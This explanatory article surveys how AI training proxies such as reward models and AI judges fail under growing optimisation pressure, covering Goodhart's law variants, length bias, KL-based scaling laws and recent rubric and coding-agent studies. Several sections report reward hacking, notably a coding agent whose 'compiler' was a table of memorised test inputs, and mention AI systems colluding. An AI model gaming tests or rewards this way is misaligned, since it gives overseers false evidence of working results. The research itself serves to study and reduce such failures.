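# Improving the proxy objectives of AI systems as optimisation pressure grows

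## What a proxy objective is and what optimisation does to it

A proxy objective is a measurable score that developers train an AI system to maximise in place of the true objective, which is what they want from the system. The true objective is usually something like "answers that help the person who asked", and nobody has a formula for that. For some outputs, the proxy is a poor measure of the true objective. When training pushes the score up gently, the true objective tends to improve too, but pushing harder moves the system towards those outputs.

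Universities want students to learn, and they use the grade point average as a proxy for learning because it is easy to measure. The average works for students who work hard at whatever courses they take, but a student who sets out to raise it can pick easier courses instead of learning more. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a survey of open research problems in machine learning.

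The best-documented case in language models is answer length. Fuller answers are often better, so people who compare two responses pick the longer one somewhat more often. A scoring model trained on their choices gives higher scores to longer answers, and a chatbot trained on those scores writes longer answers whether or not they contain more. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length, using small language models trained on three collections of preference data. On WebGPT, a collection of human judgements on long answers to questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the researchers compared scores only between answers of similar length, about 2% of the gain remained. This figure is rough because the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in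 length. In a run that stayed closer to the starting model, 15% remained. On a collection of technical questions, 53% remained.

In their other, more damaging experiment, they dropped the learned score and rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length. On WebGPT, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained on the learned score. Singhal and colleagues concede that these judges may have favoured longer answers.

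Scoring models have changed since then, but the length error remains. *One Bias After Another* (2026) includes a test in which reward models choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. DeBERTa, an older model, chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was the long one and 49.5% when it was the short one. All four newer models did better when the correct solution was short. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the widest gap of the four, choosing correctly 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was short and 56.2% when it was long.

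### From pairs of responses to a trained model

The usual way to build a proxy of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the method into three steps: training a language model that can follow instructions, collecting preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model against the reward model. He calls the resulting reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

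Preference data consist of pairs. For each prompt there are two responses and a judgement on which is better. The judge may be a paid annotator, but Singhal and colleagues also used a collection in which votes on a question-and-answer website settled the matter, and another in which a language model produced a deliberately good response and a deliberately poor one. The reward model r gives every response a single number, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the numbers for a pair into a probability:

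P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability that the formula gives for a judge preferring one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the judgements in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the judge's choice. It is about 0.13 if the model scored the preferred response two points higher than the other, and about 2.1 if it scored it two points lower.

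The reward model is normally a language model with an extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into a score. A newer variety, the generative reward model, first writes a critique of the response and derives the score from it. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), this approach failed with an ordinary 70-billion-parameter chat model as the starting point and needed a model trained in step-by-step reasoning. Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone after a model's initial training. Lambert also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is right. That score is still a proxy wherever developers want more than the check covers.

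Reinforcement learning is one of the two main ways to optimise against a reward model. The policy (the model in training, seen as a distribution over responses) produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Most set-ups subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, weighted by a coefficient β. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) sets out the exact solution to this problem, in which the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales. At β = 1, if one response scores three points above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 20. Halving β raises the factor to about 400. The factor is the same whether the three points reflect quality or a mistake in the reward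 model.

Best-of-n draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without any training. The method is crude but works well. OpenAI reports in a post on the method's mathematics that best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning in its WebGPT project.

### KL divergence as a gauge of pressure

To say how much optimisation has taken place, researchers measure how far the policy has moved. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy π₀ to the optimised policy π:

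KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is zero if the policy has not changed. If the new policy produces only responses from a set that the old policy drew from one time in a thousand, and their relative proportions stay the same, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

Best-of-n comes close to this slicing but has a softer edge, and its divergence follows in a few lines. Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score below a particular response. For a single draw u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws its density is n·u^(n−1), so the logarithm of the probability ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. Under the new density log u averages −1/n. The result is

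KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-4 therefore amounts to about 0.6 nats, best-of-64 to 3.2, and best-of-1,000 to 5.9. The logarithm grows so slowly that reaching 10 nats takes an n of about 60,000, which is why heavier optimisation needs reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's work on summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half. The real divergence for this model cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. For ordinary prose the error is negligible, because the same long answer almost never appears twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which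 is about 0.002 nats for n = 1,000 and δ of one in a billion.

KL is good for tracking one method as optimisation pressure rises, but it is a poor guide to which of two methods has applied more pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without changing the proxy or true score. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a good deal while adding almost no KL.

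### Four variants of Goodhart's law

This general phenomenon is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The law is now usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that it covers.

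- Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise: whoever picks the highest scores picks lucky errors along with real quality. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally spread out, a response two points above average on the score is on average one point better in fact.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes outputs beyond the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Longer answers may have been better throughout the reward model's training data, so the score goes on rising with length well past the point where extra length helps.
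- Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure and the action has no effect on the goal, because the two were merely correlated. A teacher who alters the marks in the grade book raises the marks and teaches nobody anything.
- Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with aims of its own, which exploits the measure. The stock example is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial Delhi, which supposedly led people to breed cobras for the money.

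Gao and colleagues tried to work out which of these they were seeing in language models. The simple noise in the first item could not fully explain their results. It makes the true objective lag behind the proxy but still rise with it, and in their experiments the true objective eventually fell. They attributed the fall mainly to the extremal variety, with responses drifting away from anything the reward model had trained on. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart because they judged their models, which were of the GPT-3 generation, too weak for it. They warned that their measurements might stop holding once models became strong enough.

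### Model error and label error

A reward model can be wrong in two ways that need different remedies. Model error is the difference between its scores and the judgements it was supposed to predict. Label error is the difference between those judgements and the true objective. Gao and colleagues illustrate label error with a robotic hand from an earlier experiment, which learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people watching rated it highly. A reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would have had no model error but would still have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

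More judgements from the same judges can reduce model error, but they do not reduce label error; the proxy just reproduces that error more faithfully. Experiments like those of Gao and colleagues, in which a large fixed reward model replaces the human judges, cannot measure label error because that model's labels are correct by definition.

The length problem involves both label error and model error. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes part of it to annotators, who may unconsciously mistake longer answers for more thorough ones. This would be label error, but the paper offers it only as a possibility and does not measure it. Singhal and colleagues found only a slight preference for longer answers in the labels of each of their three datasets. Yet on WebGPT the correlation between length and the fitted model's score was 0.72, so most of the model's strong preference for length is model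 error. When they rebalanced the WebGPT data so that long and short answers won equally often, the correlation disappeared, but the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, apparently because the reward model had learned little besides length.

When an AI model supplies the judgements, its bias towards length becomes label error, and studies from 2026 disagree about how large that bias is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 AI judges it tested on a standard set of chat questions, roughly a tenth of what studies from 2023 had reported, but it warns against generalising from its single rubric. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges favoured padded answers by a clear margin, Claude marked them down slightly, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) still found a length bias in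 all five current language-model judges it tested. These studies measured the bias in different ways, which probably accounts for much of the disagreement. To know the direction of the error in a particular judge, a developer will have to test that judge.

### The demand for proxies that withstand optimisers

Manheim and Garrabrant observe that the importance of all these effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. This leads to the claim that, in AI development, a proxy that is good enough for a weak optimiser will fail under a stronger one, so proxies have to improve as optimisers do.

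*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is an early source for the demand that proxies improve as optimisation pressure grows, but its wording is narrower. On proxy gaming, Hendrycks and colleagues write that systems encoding proxies "must become more robust to optimizers", by which they mean adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause mistakes. They reason that a neural network tasked with maximising a learned score has an incentive to find any error in it. They recommend that developers "regularly test" learned reward functions for loopholes, and they suggest monitoring as a separate line of defence. They do not say how fast proxies must improve, or that anyone should keep refitting them. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn that strong AI systems could over-optimise a faulty objective and bring about a world unlike the one people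 value.

A post on open problems from Pragmatic AI Safety, a series that Hendrycks co-wrote, makes the link to growing capability more explicit. It argues that attacks on proxies will become more powerful as models become more intelligent. It also raises the hope that if gaming the proxy becomes difficult enough, the optimiser may have no better option than to pursue the objective properly. A fully robust model of human values, it says, "should be safe to optimize". The post also lists objections, including that existing methods for making models robust considerably reduce ordinary accuracy, and that two sufficiently capable systems might collude, in which case hardening one against the other would achieve nothing. It says proxy gaming is "not clearly an area in its own right" and treats it as a mixture of robustness and detection problems.

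The claim also depends on proxies not improving automatically as AI improves. The post argues that general progress in AI barely helps adversarial robustness, but its evidence comes largely from image recognition, where even classifiers of handwritten digits are less robust than humans. Reward models differ because developers build them from the same language models they are trying to train, so better language models also give the proxy a better starting point. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models held up better under optimisation.

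## Measured laws for how proxy error grows under optimisation

Measuring how much optimisation a reward model can withstand requires scoring the true objective at many points along the way. Human judges make this expensive, because neighbouring points differ only slightly and each needs many judgements to measure precisely. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response with the higher gold score. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

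The stand-in judge is a neural network of the same kind as the proxy, so the two may share mistakes that do not show up as a gap between their scores. Gao and colleagues list such shared mistakes among the reasons their results might not carry over to human judges.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" On their scale, the starting policy's average score is zero and the gold scores have a standard deviation of one. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The same sentence won at 1,000 draws. At 30,000 the winner was a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge. Results for single questions vary erratically like this, and the regularities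 appear only in averages over many questions.

### Two curves and where they peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. The average gold score R then follows one of two curves, depending on the method of optimisation:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each experiment. This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in the previous section. Roughly, α determines how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β determines how much the proxy's errors lower it as the policy moves away.

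Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near its start, where it has an infinite slope, which cannot be right. The finite-slope alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an additional constant. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score itself.

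For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The score falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL at the peak because KL is the square of d. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at 4 nats, or about best-of-150, and returns to zero at 16 nats.

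For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It falls back to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

A better proxy has a smaller β. Halving β in the best-of-n formula doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL at which it occurs. In the reinforcement learning formula, the peak's location depends exponentially on α/β, so halving β moves the peak much further out when α is large compared with β.

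### What changes the coefficients

The size of the reward model has the most regular effect. Gao and colleagues fixed the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, and found that the best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every size and vary only β. They could therefore predict a reward model's peak gold score from its size.

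More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Training repeatedly on the same data helped much less than adding new data. The average loss on held-out pairs was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. One pass over 8,000 comparisons brought it down to 0.655. Above the threshold, gold scores rose and overoptimisation shrank as the data grew, but the paper found no simple formula for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data.

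Policy size made hardly any difference to overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, although they had expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They tested only two sizes, and more recent experiments are less reassuring.

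They also varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty acted like early stopping, because the policy stopped earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL. At a given KL, the penalty also raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

As optimisation increases, the true objective usually rises and then falls, but an imperfect proxy does not have to produce this pattern. A proxy that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them as the true objective does, so best-of-n against it does no harm at any n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example and summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found conditions under which the true objective rises throughout, falls from the beginning, or falls and then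 recovers. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the responses that optimisation selects.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference data without building a reward model. It takes the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which contains the factor e^(r/β), and solves it for the reward r. What serves as the reward is then β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the starting policy's probability for it. DPO fits the Bradley-Terry model to the preference data by adjusting the policy directly. Since there is no separate reward model to exploit, one might hope that overoptimisation would disappear.

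Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these algorithms also overoptimise. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They ran each method at seven penalty strengths and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence from the starting model grew, the win rate (how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary) rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the training data.

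Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which is essentially their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the win rate rises and then falls, but only weak evidence for the formula's logarithmic term.

Model size mattered a good deal here. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and started to get worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Under DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other. The result can therefore be read as agreeing with the earlier finding that larger reward models hold up better, and it need not contradict the finding that policy size hardly matters.

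Rafailov and colleagues also give a small example of how a policy can go wrong without a reward model. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and two judgements, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. The loss is at its minimum whenever the policy gives A and B equal probability. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them therefore minimises the loss, but so does one that puts everything on C, which nobody has judged. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, which leaves many ways for a policy to minimise the loss while favouring unjudged responses.

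### A law for labels and pressure together

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the formula for data that was missing. If a developer has M comparisons and allows the policy to move K nats from its starting point, the achievable gain in the true objective grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, so a developer with few labels gains nothing by adding pressure beyond a certain point, and more labels don't help a developer who applies little pressure.

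Their derivation starts from a simplified setting with a large set of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is a possible answer with probability p. The policy is given the M labelled pairs and then a prompt, and chooses an answer. The starting policy has no information about rewards, so its average reward is μ, and the gain is the new policy's reward minus μ. The argument for the upper bound has two parts.

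*The limit from pressure.* A standard inequality ties what a policy can gain to how far it has moved from the starting policy. For any positive number t,

t × gain ≤ K + log(average of e^(t(R − μ)) under the starting policy)

For normally distributed rewards, the last term is at most t²σ²/2, so dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

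*The limit from data.* M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are possible answers to the new prompt. The policy has no information about any other response, so choosing one earns nothing extra on average. The best it can do is pick the highest of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution, and the expected value of that draw is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. This bound holds however the developer fits the reward model.

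Since both limits apply at once,

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise across prompts. If p is near 1, a comparison collected for one prompt helps with nearly all prompts, while if p is tiny, most of the dataset is irrelevant to any given prompt. The paper does not estimate p.

With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, 2pM is 2,000, its logarithm is about 7.6, and the bound is about 3.9σ. With 1,000,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 9.9 and the bound is about 4.5σ. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the bound by 14%, and only if the pressure also rises from 7.6 to 9.9 nats, which for best-of-n means going from about 5,400 draws to about 54,000. To keep the two limits level, a process that keeps improving its proxy needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons for each additional nat. Extra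 comparisons help more when p is smaller. At p = 0.0001, the same tenfold increase raises the bound by about a third, from 2.5σ to 3.3σ.

These are ceilings, and a real system may fall well short of them. Aouad and colleagues construct a scheme that comes within a factor of √2 of the bound when the dataset is enormous and p is held fixed. It ranks a set of √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. In the example with 100,000 comparisons, the set has only 447 members, and about four of them suit any given prompt. Picking the best of four draws gains about 1σ, against a ceiling of 3.9σ.

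The theory also predicts that more optimisation stops raising the gold reward but never lowers it. Its proxy scores each response at its expected gold reward given the data, so the proxy is correct on average about any policy that optimises against it. The falls that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from reward models that are worse than this ideal.

### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model as the gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each, and paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. Finding that n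 requires the gold scores, so the figures show what a developer could gain by knowing exactly when to stop increasing n.

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve in √log M fitted peak gain with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for a straight line in M. The last two are clearly wrong, but the paper's significance test does not separate √log M from log M for this proxy. With realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the small proxy slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. The two larger proxies favoured √log M, and with noiseless labels the difference was statistically significant.

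The two formulas are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, √log M plotted against log M is almost a straight line, deviating by at most about 4% of its total rise. Each fit also had a free intercept and slope, which hides the effect of p. The experiment shows that the returns to more labels diminish at least about as fast as a logarithm, but it does little to confirm the square root, which is supported mainly by the proof.

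The fits stayed good when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled responses that approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty. They did not train a policy by reinforcement learning or use human judgements, and they name both as future work.

### Where the assumptions are weak

The normal distribution only approximates the distribution of gold scores. When Aouad and colleagues plotted gold scores for four prompts, all four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. If good responses are scarcer than the normal distribution implies, heavy selection will yield less than the formula allows.

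The distribution of the proxy's error matters too. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error is light-tailed (huge errors are extremely rare), loosening a KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach an arbitrarily high true objective. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward despite the KL penalty while being no better than the starting model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they caution that future sources of reward may not be. In the real experiments with a falling gold score, the error also grows as the policy moves further from familiar outputs, and neither case accounts for this.

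The data limit depends on the least realistic assumption, that responses are independent. In the simplified world, a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models learn features such as correctness or tone and apply them to text they have never seen. All the test responses in the 70-billion-parameter experiment answered new prompts, so the theory, taken literally, would have allowed almost no gain, yet the proxies did gain. The quantity p has to account for all of this generalisation. The limit from pressure is more robust because it does not require responses to be independent.

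The theory also assumes that someone chose the pairs before learning anything about the rewards. Developers deliberately break this assumption when they collect new judgements on the current policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to several rounds of such collection and predicted that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

### Measurements on current models and agents

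In 2026 several groups looked for the same pattern in reinforcement learning with rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. The proxy is the rubric and its judge together.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps they tested the models on separate benchmarks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a judge about 20 times as expensive, for the gold score. On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Errors in the gold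 judge could produce this decline if they change as the policy changes, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not rule this out. A fixed bias would only shift the whole curve up or down.

Policy size had no consistent effect on the decline in gold score in these runs. On science questions, the average gold score over the last 200 steps was 16 points below the peak for the smallest model, 22 for the mid-sized one and 17 for the largest.

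Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies against judges of different quality. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 76–83% of criteria, and the stronger, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. At each checkpoint they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weaker judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. When they repeated the weaker-judge run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. In this setting, as in the GPT-3 experiments, the quality of the proxy mattered far more than the size of the policy.

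In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit votes and used it to label data for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smaller judges then chose between fresh pairs of stories from a policy in training. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. But when the judge reasoned before choosing, larger policies peaked sooner. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion one around step 130, while the two smallest were still near their best when the run ended around step 460. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses faster, but the experiment does not show that this is the cause.

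The reasoning judges were also more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that answered directly, yet the policies trained with them were worse in seven of eight matched comparisons. After their peak, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points on an Elo scale, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons, against 60 points for those trained with direct judges. The gold judge was a direct judge from the same model family, which may have biased the result. When Raychev and colleagues used a larger judge for 80 comparisons, it preferred the direct judges' policies in 42, about half.

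These studies track training by steps and none fits α and β, so it is unclear whether the 2022 curves hold for current models trained by reinforcement learning against AI judges.

Coding agents are harder still to place on a KL axis, because much of the optimisation happens while the agent writes code, runs tests and tries again. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel, along with tests for each individual feature. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so this is a loose trend and much weaker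 evidence than the fits to reward models.

Some of the gap is probably incompetence rather than exploitation, since an agent can build each feature honestly and fail to make them work together. Other cases are clearly exploitation, such as the 2,900-line "compiler" one agent produced, which was really a table of memorised test inputs. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. More searching did not reliably shrink the gap. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three search strategies that Zhao and colleagues tried, and across the agents the most severe gaps often widened as the search went on.

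## Why a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons held back from its training data. These come from the same policy as the training data, so the check measures how often the reward model agrees with the judges about the old policy's outputs. Optimisation then produces a new policy that concentrates on whatever the reward model scores highest. This may be why the reasoning judges in the creative-writing experiments did better on a fixed test set, yet training with them produced worse policies.

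Suppose every response deserves a score of zero, and a reward model scores all of them correctly except one, which it gives 10 points. If the starting policy produces that response one time in a million, the model's average error is only 0.00001 points, and a test on 10,000 of the policy's responses has about a 1% chance of including the mistake. Now suppose a developer trains the policy against this reward model with a KL penalty of weight β. The ideal policy multiplies the flawed response's probability by e^(10/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. At β = 1 the factor is about 22,000, and the flawed response makes up about 2% of the new policy's outputs. At β = 0.5 the factor is about 485 million, and the flawed response makes up 99.8%. The change is abrupt because a policy that gives only this response has a KL divergence of log 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats, from the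 starting policy. The penalty for that divergence exceeds the 10 points gained only when β is above about 0.72.

Errors that cancel out on average cause trouble too. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's Curse* describes a choice among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, yet whoever picks the highest one will choose a losing action about 90% of the time. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and it gets worse as the number of options grows. The standard remedy is to mark down high estimates, especially noisy ones. That requires knowing how noisy each estimate is, and a wide search tends to select options whose noise has been underestimated.

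### How much of a high score is real

The simplest case has an exact answer. Let V be a response's true value, X the reward model's error and U = V + X the score, each measured from its average. If V and X are independent and normally distributed, then

expected V at score u = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of V from U, which is Cov(V, U)/Var(U). Because V and X are independent, Cov(V, U) = Cov(V, V + X) = Var(V).

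If the error has the same variance as the true value, half of any apparent gain is real. Halving the error variance raises the share to two thirds, and halving it again raises it to four fifths. Reaching 90% requires an error variance one ninth that of the true value. For any given error variance, the share is the same at every score, so more optimisation always helps.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If c is the covariance between true value and error, the share becomes

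(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c)

The result assumes that the true value varies more than the error, which keeps the share positive. Otherwise the share can be negative. For example, if the true value has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the share is −0.25, so each extra point of score comes with an average drop of a quarter of a point in true value. This requires a large error that tends to be highest on poor responses.

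Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that among responses scoring above a threshold, the correlation between score and true value shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, even while the expected true value keeps growing. So a developer who finds hardly any correlation among the top-scoring responses cannot conclude that further optimisation is useless.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The regression formula depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is an example. An error drawn from it exceeds 10 about once in 940 draws, whereas a true value drawn from a standard normal distribution exceeds 10 about once in 10²³. Under these conditions, a response that scores above 10 almost certainly does so because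 of a large error.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post that Kwa and colleagues later developed into their paper, explains the difference by the most likely way to reach a high total. When the true value and the error are both normally distributed, a high total most likely combines a fairly high true value with a fairly high error, because an extreme value of either is very unlikely. When the error is heavy-tailed, a high total most likely combines one enormous error with an ordinary true value. In the heavy-tailed case, a little selection still raises the expected true value, but as the threshold rises further, it falls back to the average of the unselected responses.

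This happens only if the error's tail is heavier than the true value's by more than a linear factor. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential, and the true value is independent of the error and has no upper limit, the expected true value grows indefinitely.

To prove that a KL penalty does not prevent this failure, Kwa and colleagues build a policy that raises the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. Since those outputs score at least t, the average proxy score rises by about c or more. The policy's KL divergence from the original shrinks to zero as t grows. With scores from the same Student's t distribution, c = 10 and t = 1,000, the policy gives an output scoring above t 1% of the time and raises the average score by at least 10 points. Its KL divergence is about 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2. If scores were normally distributed, a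 policy with that divergence could raise the average by at most 0.55 standard deviations.

This proves that such policies exist, but leaves open whether training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, training is more likely to raise both the reward and the KL without limit, in which case the true value may still grow. They are more worried about set-ups that hold KL at a fixed target, where the easiest way to raise the score may be to make a rare exploit more extreme while ordinary quality falls.

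Their finding that open reward models look light-tailed is based partly on Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model whose scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a stronger method might find ones that are easier to exploit.

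Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce an error. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to increase gains or reduce losses beyond the cap.

### When the error depends on the true value

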